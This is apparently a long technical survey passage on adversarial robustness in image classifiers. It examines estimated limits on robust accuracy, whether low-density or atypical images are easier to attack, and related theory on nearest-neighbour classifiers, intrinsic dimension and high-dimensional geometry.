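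More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1, and the average over all test images is also below 0.1. The images that the best adversarially trained networks got wrong had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23. Zhang and Evans required the error region to have an average score of at least 0.17, and searched for it with balls, or with cubes for l-infinity attackers. For a classifier with 8% ordinary error and an attack budget of 8/255, this requirement lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack, from 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%.

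This limit is more realistic but less certain. Zhang and Evans describe 82% as the maximum one can hope for, but their search is again a heuristic and may have missed a better region. The estimate from boxes was also 82%, for a lower ordinary error, and using half-spaces then raised it by almost twelve percentage points. Their search also had to use half of the 10,000 test images, because the training images have no such labels.

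The threshold of 0.17 comes from existing networks, so the limit applies only to classifiers whose misclassified images are at least as ambiguous as theirs. A future network that makes fewer errors on ambiguous images could exceed the limit.

Ambiguous images also account for only a small part of current networks' failures. Zhang and Evans let one adversarially trained network skip the 2% of images with a label uncertainty above 0.7. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% on all images to 60.4% on the rest, close to 60.7%, the most it could reach by skipping any 2% of the images. The attack had succeeded on nearly all of the skipped images, but it also succeeded on about 40% of the rest.

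### How close trained networks are

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. In April 2026, its best network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The 2018 network that Mahloujifar and colleagues used for comparison has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the leaderboard, below the 47.04% they took from its original evaluation, because AutoAttack is stronger.

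The best network has an ordinary error of 6.3% and an error under attack of 26.3%. The half-space is an error region with a slightly lower ordinary error, and its error under attack is only 6.3%. Because such a region exists, concentration doesn't explain any of the 20-percentage-point gap between their errors under attack. The network's accuracy under attack, 73.7%, is only about eight points below the limit of about 82% estimated from label uncertainty, although that estimate assumed a slightly higher ordinary error.

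The network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who also gave what appears to be the most recent estimate of the limit. They took a different approach, training networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images and fitting a curve to the results:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

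L is the network's combined loss on ordinary and attacked images, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as networks and datasets grow, but the constant E (a number here, not an error region) remains. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, which scaling would not exceed.

Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and reaching the predicted limit would take too much computation to be practical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their largest training run used a little over 10^21 operations.

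Human performance was also near 90% in their small study of images attacked with AutoAttack. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to the attack, which had changed about a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. For example, a horse no longer looked like a horse, but the benchmark still counts "horse" as the right answer. A classifier that always agreed with people would therefore be marked wrong on these images.

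The concentration estimates don't include this loss, because they compare each altered image with its own true label. So the estimates of 90% from the benchmark and 93.7% or more from concentration can both be right. The predicted 90% is harder to reconcile with the 82% from Zhang and Evans. If larger-scale training brings a network with 8% ordinary error above 82%, either its errors are less ambiguous than those of earlier networks, or the search with cubes missed a more robust region.

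## Are points in sparse regions easier to attack?

The best error regions in the previous section belong to classifiers that nobody has trained, so they don't show whether real networks are weak in sparse regions. To test that, we have to attack natural images and compare the success rate on images near the training data with the rate on images far from it. Zhang and colleagues did this for adversarially trained networks, and their attacks succeeded more often on the distant images.

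### Success rises with distance

Zhang and colleagues used two networks that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and trained their own networks for Fashion-MNIST and a collection of German traffic signs. They sorted the test images into bins by mean l2 distance to the five nearest training images in feature space, attacked every correctly classified image, and calculated the attack's success rate in each bin.

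They used the l-infinity version of an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. They ran it from two starting points, the image plus random noise and a uniform grey image, because some networks have gradients that mislead an attack. An attack counted as successful if the change stayed within the budget used in training, which was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for the other two datasets.

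It matters that the analysis excluded misclassified images. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of the images near the training data and 40% of the distant ones, and attacks succeed on 20% of the correctly classified images in each group. The total error under attack is then 24% for the near images and 52% for the distant ones, even though the attack works equally well on both.

On all four datasets, attacks tended to succeed more often on test images farther from the training data. Most MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test images were close to the training data, and attacks on those rarely succeeded. On CIFAR-10, robustness fell gradually as the distance grew. The trend persisted when the researchers changed k or took the features from an ordinary network.

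They found the same trend on CIFAR-10 for a network trained with a certified defence, which minimises an upper bound on the loss that any attack within the budget could cause. For some images, the bound proves that no such attack can succeed. But the training can lower the bound only for training images, so it doesn't guarantee much for a test image far from all of them.

Zhang and colleagues call the correlation strong, but histograms without a correlation coefficient can make a weak relationship look strong. Suppose five equally large bins have success rates of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. The bars rise in a straight line, but the correlation between an image's bin and whether the attack on it succeeds is only 0.29. If we took one image on which the attack succeeded and one on which it failed, and guessed that it succeeded on the more distant one, we would be right about two times in three.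 The most distant bins also contain few images, so their success rates are the least certain, and the researchers left out some of those bars for this reason.

The attack also missed many vulnerable images. It succeeded on 37.9% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, while the same network's RobustBench result implies that AutoAttack succeeds on about 49% of them. We don't know how far the missed images are from the training data, so a stronger attack could flatten the trend (if most are close) or make it steeper (if most are far away).

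### Comparing whole datasets

Zhang and colleagues also compared datasets by their average distance between test and training images. To make the distances comparable, they standardised each feature and divided the distances by the square root of the number of features. The last column of this table is calculated from the previous two and includes images that the network misclassifies without an attack.

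| Dataset | Budget | Mean distance | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success | Total error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.399 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 11.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.423 | 86.1% | 6.4% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.672 | 87.0% | 37.9% | 46.0% |

CIFAR-10 has the longest nearest-neighbour distance and the highest attack success, as we would expect. Fashion-MNIST and MNIST don't fit this pattern, because test images are farther from the training data on Fashion-MNIST but attacks succeed less often. The comparison between them isn't fair, though, because the MNIST attacker has three times the budget. The researchers chose a budget of 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST because training with a larger one greatly reduced the network's accuracy.

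The order also depends on which errors we count. By total error under attack, the three datasets are in the same order as their nearest-neighbour distances, but Fashion-MNIST is second only because its network makes many mistakes even without an attack.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the overall distributions of training and test images. With features from the adversarially trained networks, the divergence is 0.046 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.119 for MNIST and 0.571 for CIFAR-10, which ranks the datasets in the same order as attack success. But three datasets can be ranked in only six ways, so a measure unrelated to robustness would match that order by chance one time in six.

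The survey by Xiong and colleagues describes a similar comparison by Shafahi and colleagues, who found that datasets with a higher possible class density allow more robust classifiers. Simple pictures on plain backgrounds repeat the same pixel values, so they fill less of the space of possible images and are more densely packed. MNIST is denser than CIFAR-10 in this sense, and classifiers trained on it were more robust, even after the researchers enlarged its images to match the pixel count of CIFAR-10 images. The number of pixels therefore doesn't explain the difference, but the two datasets also differ in contrast and in how similar their classes look.

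Naseer and colleagues compared classes within a dataset and, according to Xiong and colleagues, found that a class's density was a better predictor of its robustness than its number of examples. But they identified low-density classes as those the network misclassified under the smallest changes. Because this method infers low density from vulnerability, the result can't be evidence that low-density classes are more vulnerable.

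Other researchers have compared networks instead of datasets. Pang and colleagues trained networks to gather the features of each class tightly around a centre. Xiong and colleagues report that this made the networks more robust, both with and without adversarial training. The method also places the class centres as far apart as possible, so the improvement could come from the larger gaps between classes.

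Dense features may also result from robust training. *RDI* (2025), which proposes a robustness measure based on a network's features, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on five image datasets. Almost all of the adversarially trained networks scored higher. The paper attributes this to adversarial training moving images away from the decision boundary and concentrating the images of each class. Neither study shows that, within a single network, the images in sparse regions are the vulnerable ones.

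### Faded digits

The faded digits from an earlier section belong to a larger blind-spot test, in which Zhang and colleagues changed every pixel value x before the attack:

$$x' = \alpha x + \beta$$

On their scale, −0.5 is black and 0.5 is white. An α below 1 lowers the contrast, and a positive β brightens the whole image. People can still read the digits easily, and the network classified about 98% of them correctly. The researchers treated the altered images as new natural images and attacked them.

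A fixed threshold would favour the attacker, because a change of 0.3 is larger relative to a faded image than to the original. The experiment therefore also used a stricter threshold, 0.3α, which shrinks with the contrast. With α = 0.7, attack success rose from 9.7% to 82% under the stricter threshold and to nearly 99% under the fixed one.

The first four columns of the next table are their MNIST results under the stricter threshold. The last column is our calculation of the maximum brightness the attacker can give a black background pixel, −0.5α + β + 0.3α.

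| α | β | Accuracy | Attack success | Brightest possible background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.70% | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 15.20% | −0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 52.30% | −0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 82.45% | −0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 82.50% | −0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 95.45% | −0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 0.01 |

Attack success rises in the order of the last column. The results under the original threshold of 0.3 fit the same order. For example, with α = 0.9 and β = 0, the background can reach −0.15 and attacks succeed on 75.20% of the images. This result falls between the third and fourth rows.

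This suggests that the weakness comes from the limited budget used in adversarial training. With a budget of 0.3, an attack could not make a black pixel brighter than −0.2, so the network wasn't trained to handle brighter backgrounds. The backgrounds of the transformed images are also no brighter than −0.2 before an attack, which would explain why accuracy hardly changes without one, but attacks can push them past that level. Thirteen results for one network don't prove this explanation, but the Fashion-MNIST results follow almost the same pattern.

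The test therefore supports the idea that adversarial training protects a network only near its training examples. But with α = 0.7 and β = 0, attack success was more than eight times as high, although the distances barely changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in distance is too small to detect these images reliably, so a short neighbour distance does not guarantee that an image is hard to attack.

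This also makes the term "blind spot" rather vague. The researchers define it as a place far from all training examples "in some embedding space", but the faded digits aren't far away in the embedding space they measured. They also estimate that about 50% of CIFAR-10 test images are already in blind spots. They don't explain this figure, but it is close to the share of test images on which the network fails under attack. If they took the figure from that share, it includes the 13% that the network misclassifies without an attack, which their definition excludes. It also depends on the assumption that every vulnerable image is in a sparse region, which is the claim in question.

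Fading and brightening the images also made attacks succeed more often against certified defences. Wong and Kolter trained one MNIST network to resist attacks of up to 0.1. The attack succeeded on 2.15% of the original images, but on 80.7% after a change of α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, even with the threshold lowered to 0.09. The change reduced accuracy only from 97.5% to 97.4%. The same change raised attack success from 12.2% to 45.6% on a network by Sinha and colleagues, whose l2 threshold of 2 was also lowered with the contrast.

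Ding and colleagues had found a related effect when they changed a whole dataset without changing what its pictures showed. According to Xiong and colleagues, gradually smoothing MNIST images made networks less robust, while pushing CIFAR-10 pixels towards their extreme values made networks more robust. Ordinary accuracy stayed about the same in both cases, so we can't use a network's accuracy on a set of images to judge how easy those images are to attack.

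### Atypical images

Another way to find rare images is to look for training examples that a network has to memorise. The memorisation value of a training image x compares networks trained with and without it:

$$\operatorname{mem}(x) = \Pr(\text{correct on } x \text{ after training with } x) - \Pr(\text{correct on } x \text{ after training without } x)$$

For example, if networks classify an image correctly 95% of the time when it is in the training set and 25% of the time when it isn't, its memorisation value is 0.70. Training on the other images is usually not enough for the networks to classify this one correctly, so they have to learn its label from the image itself.

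In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) called a training image atypical if its memorisation value was above 0.15. By this definition, about 40% of CIFAR-100 training images are atypical. They called a test image atypical if its correct classification depended strongly on an atypical training image. Typical test images had no such dependence, and ordinary networks classified them correctly at least 80% of the time.

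Xu and colleagues report accuracy with and without an attack for both groups. We can calculate the attack success rate from these two figures if we assume that an image the network already gets wrong stays wrong under attack. The results are for standard adversarial training, at the point in training when overall robustness was highest. Xu and colleagues used 50 classes from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs.

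| Dataset and budget | Test images | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Typical | 90.6% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| | Atypical | 29.5% | 7.7% | 73.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 4/255 | Typical | 97.5% | 85.3% | 12.5% |
| | Atypical | 41.5% | 9.6% | 76.9% |

Atypical images are easier to attack, even among images that the network classifies correctly. The difference appears for every training method in the comparison. On CIFAR-100, attack success rates range from 27% to 42% for typical images and from 60% to 79% for atypical ones.

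Most of the gap in accuracy under attack between typical and atypical CIFAR-100 images still comes from ordinary misclassification. Accuracy under attack was 59% on the typical images and 7.7% on the atypical ones. If attacks had succeeded on correctly classified atypical images at the same 34.9% rate as on typical ones, accuracy under attack on the atypical images would have been about 19%. Ordinary misclassification therefore accounts for about 40 percentage points of the gap, and the higher attack success rate accounts for the remaining eleven or twelve.

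We should expect attacks to succeed more often in regions where the network already misclassifies more images. An image's margin is its distance from the decision boundary, counted as negative if the image is on the wrong side. Suppose the attack budget is 1 and the margins in one region are spread evenly from −2 to 8. The network then misclassifies 20% of the images, and attacks succeed on one eighth of the rest. If the margins in another region are spread evenly from −6 to 4, the network misclassifies 60%, and attacks succeed on a quarter of the rest. Attack success can therefore be higher in a region because the network is worse at classifying images there.

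The network learns to classify atypical images much more easily than it learns to resist attacks on them. In the CIFAR-100 training curves, ordinary accuracy on the atypical test images rose to about 40%, but accuracy under attack stayed near 10%. By then, the larger of the two networks correctly classified almost all the atypical training images even under attack. Xu and colleagues argue that one or a few examples of a rare kind of image are too few for robustness to carry over to new images of that kind.

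However, an atypical image need not have a large r_k. Memorisation depends on labels, and some atypical images resemble another class. One example is a plate that looks very like an apple. It could have many apples as close neighbours, which would give it a small r_k, although the network can learn its label only by memorising it. The definition of typical test images also excludes those that ordinary networks often get wrong, so the typical and atypical groups differ in difficulty as well as rarity.

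Atypical training images can even make typical images easier to attack. When Xu and colleagues trained the smaller network without any atypical images, its accuracy on typical test images was 92% without an attack and 52% under attack. Adding all the atypical images lowered these figures to 85% and 44%, so attack success rose from about 43% to 48%. The researchers suggest that memorising the apple-like plate makes it harder for the network to tell plates from apples. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, mentions another study that also concluded that atypical examples can harm robustness.

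Xiong and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues found robustness harder to achieve on datasets in which many classes have few examples. Wang and colleagues showed that, for classes with normal distributions, the gap in robustness between common and rare classes depends on both the imbalance and the distance between the classes. This result agrees with the six-point example in the first section, where the most isolated point had the largest margin.

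### Attacks that steer by density

In the experiments so far, density is measured at the image where the attack starts, but attackers can also use it to choose how to change that image. Zhu and colleagues designed an attack that changes an image in a direction that raises the network's error and lowers the local density. Xiong and colleagues report that this made the adversarial examples more likely to fool other networks trained on the same data.

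*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) recommends moving toward dense regions instead. Its attacker wants a detector to accept a malicious input as legitimate, but has only an estimate of the detector's scoring function. That estimate is unreliable in regions without data, so an input it scores as legitimate there may not fool the real detector. The method therefore penalizes low density, calculated with a kernel density estimate from legitimate examples. This keeps the attack close to inputs that the detector is likely to accept.

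Both methods treat a classifier's behaviour as poorly determined where data are scarce. Zhu and colleagues exploit this, while the earlier method counts it as a risk for the attacker. Neither result shows which natural images are easiest to attack.

### Other signs of vulnerability

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) found that ordinary adversarial examples were still common after training on 66 million samples from an artificial source, which suggests that sparse training data is not the whole explanation. Restricting the attack to images that the source could have generated made it over 90% less effective. It still worked on a small group of images, which were close to the true boundary between the classes and harder for people to classify.

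In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and Sasaki (2021) found adversarial examples among computer-generated pictures of objects that came from the same distribution as the training images. They regard this as evidence that vulnerability arises because most data points are close to a class boundary. Images near a class boundary can be in dense or sparse regions.

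These results don't contradict the histograms from Zhang and colleagues, because their distant images may also be close to another class. Separating the two explanations would require comparing images at the same distance from the nearest other class but with different r_k, which the histograms don't do.

It would also help to know whether r_k predicts vulnerability better than simpler measures. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, trained a network to predict which images are easiest and hardest to attack. It worked on unseen images and target networks, and outperformed measures of the target network's uncertainty. Since vulnerability is partly predictable across networks, something about the images themselves must contribute to it. Density is one candidate, and r_k could be compared with their trained network as a predictor of vulnerability.

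The result may depend on how one measures vulnerability. *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) counted how many steps an attack needed to change a network's prediction for each CIFAR-10 image. Images at a similar distance from the decision boundary could need very different numbers of steps, so an image could be easy to attack by one measure and hard by the other. Zhang and colleagues tested only whether an attack succeeded within a fixed budget.

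### Text and tables

Most of this evidence comes from images, and Xiong and colleagues warn that findings about data and robustness may not apply to other kinds of data. Evidence from text suggests that feature-space density helps predict ordinary mistakes. Li and colleagues used their class densities to rank news articles from most to least likely to be misclassified. The average misclassified article was about 14% of the way down the list, compared with 50% for a random order.

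Most of this success came from comparing the predicted class with its closest rival. Lying between two classes was a better sign of a mistake than lying in a sparse part of the predicted class. The best results combined both signals, but gave low density a weight of only 0.2 in most datasets and 0.01 in a set of photographs from 100 classes.

Li and colleagues also tested the ranking on collections in which half of the texts had been attacked. On the news articles, the average misclassified text was about 24% of the way down the ranking. But they calculated the densities after the attack, so this result doesn't show whether the densities of the original texts would have predicted which attacks would succeed.

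*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applies the idea of Raina and Gales to language, measuring the smallest change to a text that alters a network's prediction. It notes that little earlier research on text had examined which examples were the most useful to attack during training. Qaraei and colleagues, whom Xiong and colleagues cite, studied text classification with an extremely large number of labels and gave rare labels more weight in training to make them more robust. A text with a rare label can still have many similar texts around it, so this is evidence about scarce labels, not large neighbour distances.

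For tabular data, such as loan applications or medical records, a more basic problem is how to define distance. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) points out that the distances used to limit changes to images don't transfer to tables, and that researchers have done comparatively little work on the constraints that tables impose. An attacker can't change an applicant's age and income independently of the other entries and still have a believable record. Measuring neighbour distance also requires deciding how many years of age count as much as a thousand dollars of income, or how far apart two occupations are. Different choices would change the r_k rankings, and perhaps the relationship between density and attack success.

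## Does low density cause the vulnerability?

Attacks on adversarially trained networks succeed more often on images far from the training data, but the shortage of nearby training images may not be the reason. The distant images may also resemble another class or be hard to recognise, and either property could explain their vulnerability.

### Robust learning needs more data

The best-supported link between scarce data and vulnerability concerns the size of the whole training set. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an ordinary one. They studied two classes, +1 and −1, centred at θ and −θ in d dimensions, where θ has length √d. Each coordinate has normal noise with standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

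A single example is then enough to train an ordinary classifier with at most 1% error. Multiplying the example by its label gives a vector w, and the sign of w·x classifies a new point x. Averaging n such vectors, where n is about ε²√d times a constant, keeps the error at 1% against an l-infinity attacker with a fixed budget ε of up to 1/4. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning method has an error close to 50% under attack.

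Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. A w made from one example has the right value in each coordinate plus noise of size 5. The noise mostly cancels in the sum w·x, so the classifier gets fewer than one point in 10,000 wrong. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can shift every coordinate against the sign of w, which makes the noise add up instead of cancelling, and the classifier gets about half of the points wrong. Averaging four examples halves the noise in w, and the attack then works on fewer than one point in 1,000. If d were 16 times larger and the ordinary problem equally hard, a robust classifier would need about four times as many examples, but an ordinary one would still need only one.

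Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar gap on CIFAR-10. Under attack, their network classified almost all training images correctly but only 47% of test images, far below its ordinary accuracy. On a dataset of house-number images, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses how much this depends on the amount of training data.

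The extra data isn't always necessary. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is either 1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of these values undoes any change smaller than 1, so robust classification needs no more examples than ordinary classification. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robust classification.

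These results concern the total amount of data, not local density. In the model with normal noise, whether an attack on a point succeeds depends on the point's position along one direction, w. The density of its class at that point depends on the point's distance from the class centre in all 10,000 dimensions, so r_k would be almost useless for predicting which points are vulnerable. A dataset can therefore be too small for robust learning even if its isolated points are no more vulnerable than the rest.

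### What adversarial training guarantees

Zhang and colleagues' claim that limited training data guarantee robustness only near the training examples relates more directly to local density. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) worked out how little space such a guarantee covers. They assumed that each class lies on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An l2 attacker can leave the surface in any direction, so a robust classifier must be right everywhere within a tube of radius ε around the surface. Adversarial training, at best, makes the classifier right within a ball of radius ε around each training point.

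Suppose the data form a flat two-dimensional sheet in 3,072 dimensions, and the training points form a square grid just fine enough for the balls to cover the sheet. By their formula, the balls still fill at most π/3072, or about 0.1%, of the tube. In so many dimensions, almost all the tube's volume is near its outer edge, where each ball reaches only the points almost directly above its centre. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) concludes that an attacker confined to these balls during training can't generate examples throughout the tube.

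This argument applies to dense regions too. If a test image is at distance s from its nearest training image, the guarantee covers changes of up to ε − s, and none when s exceeds ε. Two different photographs almost always differ by more than 8/255 in some colour value, so the guarantee covers hardly any CIFAR-10 test images, however dense their surroundings. But even the 2018 network by Madry and colleagues resists attacks on more than 40% of test images, so its robustness must extend well beyond the balls. Low density would cause vulnerability only if this robustness weakened gradually with distance from the training data, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the geometry.

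### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

For the simplest nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, we can calculate the effect of distance exactly. Let s be the distance from a test point to the nearest training example of its own class, and D the distance to the nearest example of another class. An attack of size ε can lengthen the first distance to at most s + ε and shorten the second to at least D − ε. The label therefore can't change as long as

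$$\epsilon < \frac{D - s}{2}$$

Both density and separation between classes matter for robustness. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) explain informally in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* that a nearest-neighbour classifier is robust when points with opposite labels are far apart and test points lie close to training data.

Suppose a test point is at 0 on a line, with the nearest example of its own class at −2 and the nearest of the other class at 3. The boundary is halfway between the examples, at 0.5, and a budget of 1 is enough to cross it. If we add an example of the point's own class at −0.2, the boundary moves to 1.4 and the same attack fails. In this case, a lack of nearby data causes the vulnerability.

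If the original own-class example is at 2 instead of −2, both distances stay the same and the formula still guarantees only 0.5, but the boundary is at 2.5 and the point is safe. Isolation is therefore dangerous when a point lies between its own class and another, but not when its own class lies between it and the other class.

The data density needed for robustness also depends on the learning method. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared the nearest-neighbour classifier with a method whose guarantees hold only inside balls around its training points. For two parallel flat sheets of m dimensions, one per class, the second method needs at least 2^(m/2) times as many training points to guarantee the same robustness. With 20 dimensions, it needs at least 1,024 times as many.

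#### When labels are uncertain

More data can make a nearest-neighbour classifier less robust if the labels are uncertain. Suppose a line has 100 training points per unit of length, and a random tenth of them have the other label. The nearest point with the other label is then about 0.05 away on average. With 1,000 points per unit, it is about 0.005 away, so an attacker can change the prediction by moving the input a shorter distance. Wang and colleagues proved that, for any fixed number of neighbours k, the distance an attacker must move an input shrinks to zero as the sample grows in regions where labels are uncertain, provided the label probabilities vary smoothly.

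They also proved that the classifier approaches the robustness of the Bayes-optimal one, which knows the true label probabilities, if k is of the order of

$$\sqrt{d\,n\log n}$$

So many neighbours vote that their labels reliably reflect the local average. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, the expression is about 40,800, or more than four fifths of the training set, before multiplying by any constants. It is not known whether k must be this large.

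Wang and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a classifier may lack robustness. It might not be robust even with unlimited data, it might have too few training examples, or its training algorithm might be at fault. Low density can explain only the second. Their remedy removes training data. It keeps the points whose labels confidently agree with those around them, then discards the fewest other points needed to ensure that no two points with different labels are close together. On three datasets, this method performed about as well as or better than both the standard classifier and one with adversarial training.

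#### Optimal rates under attack

A recent theorem separates the cost of limited data from the cost of the attack. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far the error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error without one. They worked out the smallest excess that any method can guarantee over a broad family of distributions. In one standard case, the probability of each label changes gradually, and only a small share of points have a label that is nearly a coin toss. The excess is then, up to constant factors,

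$$n^{-2/(d+2)} + \epsilon$$

More data shrinks only the first term. Halving that term takes four times as many examples in two dimensions and about 2,000 times as many in 20 dimensions. The second term comes from points that an adversarial perturbation can move across the decision boundary, and for the worst distributions it remains even if we know the distribution exactly.

The theorem assumes that the density has a positive lower bound throughout a cube, so it doesn't apply to nearly empty regions. But it shows that points near a boundary can be vulnerable without any shortage of data.

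### Crowded points beside the boundary

The main alternative explanation for the vulnerability is closeness to another class. Suppose one class has ten points between −0.059 and −0.05, and the other has ten points between 0.05 and 0.059, plus a lone point at 3. The decision boundary is at 0.

| Points | Distance to second-nearest point | Margin | Attack with a budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crowded groups | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.05 to 0.059 | Succeeds on all 20 |
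| Lone point | About 2.94 | 3 | Fails |

Adding a thousand points to each group wouldn't help, because the boundary is already in the right place and the classes are only 0.1 apart.

The classes in real image datasets don't seem to be this close. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the l-infinity distance from every image to the nearest training image of a different class. They set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

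| Dataset | Attack budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the closest class is right under any attack that moves a point by less than r, because the point is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on attack size.

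The l-infinity distance makes this test easy to pass, because two nearly identical pictures count as far apart if a single colour value differs a lot. The classifier in the proof also depends on the full extent of each class, not just a sample. The measurements therefore show that a robust classifier for these images could exist, but not that anyone can learn it from the available data.

Yang and colleagues blame current training methods, partly because robustly trained networks did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two of these methods and improved accuracy under attack. Dropout adds no images and leaves every r_k in pixel space unchanged, so at least some of the vulnerability comes from how the network learns.

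The distance between classes also affects how much data robust learning needs. Xiong and colleagues describe a result by Bhattacharjee and co-authors for linear classifiers. The extra data needed for robustness grows in proportion to the number of dimensions when the attack budget is close to the distance between classes, but no extra data is needed when that distance is much larger than the budget. The same density could therefore be adequate for two well-separated classes and too low for two that are close together.

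### Intrinsic dimension

Points may also differ in vulnerability because they differ in local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data around a point vary. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016) proved this for the classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*. Their attacker chooses a training example of the wrong class and moves the test point straight towards it until that example becomes the test point's nearest neighbour. As the local intrinsic dimension rises, the required change tends to zero as a share of the original distance between the two points.

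Furon (2022), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, calculated the full distribution of this share for large datasets, where the attacker moves an example towards the test point instead. To raise the example from rank a to rank b, the typical share is about

$$1 - \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\ell}$$

where ℓ is the local intrinsic dimension. Turning the hundredth neighbour into the first takes about 37% of the distance when ℓ = 10, but only 9% when ℓ = 50. A later paper by Amsaleg and co-authors had claimed that any larger change is certain to work. Furon's distribution contradicts this, because some neighbourhoods need more than the typical amount.

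The formula gives the change as a share of the distance, so the absolute change also depends on r_k. If two points have the same local intrinsic dimension but one has twice the r_100, the attacker has to move that point's hundredth neighbour twice as far, so isolation protects against this kind of attack.

But regions with higher intrinsic dimension, where the data vary in more directions, also tend to have longer neighbour distances. A ranking by r_k can therefore mix two opposing effects, since longer distances make the attack harder and higher intrinsic dimension makes it easier. These theorems describe changes in neighbour rank, and we don't know how closely a trained network's boundaries follow them.

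### Wrong labels and difficult images

A wrong label can create a weak spot in a dense region. If a network memorises a cat image labelled "dog" among hundreds of similar cat images, an attacker may be able to alter many of those images so that they fall in the small region the network classifies as "dog". Xiong and colleagues list mislabelled training data among the properties that affect robustness. Adding more correctly labelled cat images might help, even though the wrong label caused the weakness rather than a lack of neighbours.

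Difficulty could produce the opposite pattern, with vulnerable images in sparse regions. A picture of a deer half hidden behind a tree is unusual, so it may have a large r_k. It also shows less of the deer, so an attacker has less evidence to overcome. Training on more pictures of half-hidden deer would probably improve the network's guess, but this image would still show only part of the deer. If many CIFAR-10 images with large r_k are like this, attack success will rise with r_k even though adding data would only partly reduce the vulnerability.

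### Two spheres with uniform density

Attacks succeeded in an experiment with artificial data even though the points in each class were equally dense everywhere. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used two classes, each spread uniformly over the surface of a sphere in 500 dimensions. The spheres were concentric, with radii of 1 and 1.3.

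A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search that kept every altered point on its original sphere, so that its true label could not change, still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Geometry explains why such rare errors can be so close to everything. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can't be more than about

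$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ^(−1) is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of at most 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million allows about 0.23. The distances for their trained networks were close to this limit.

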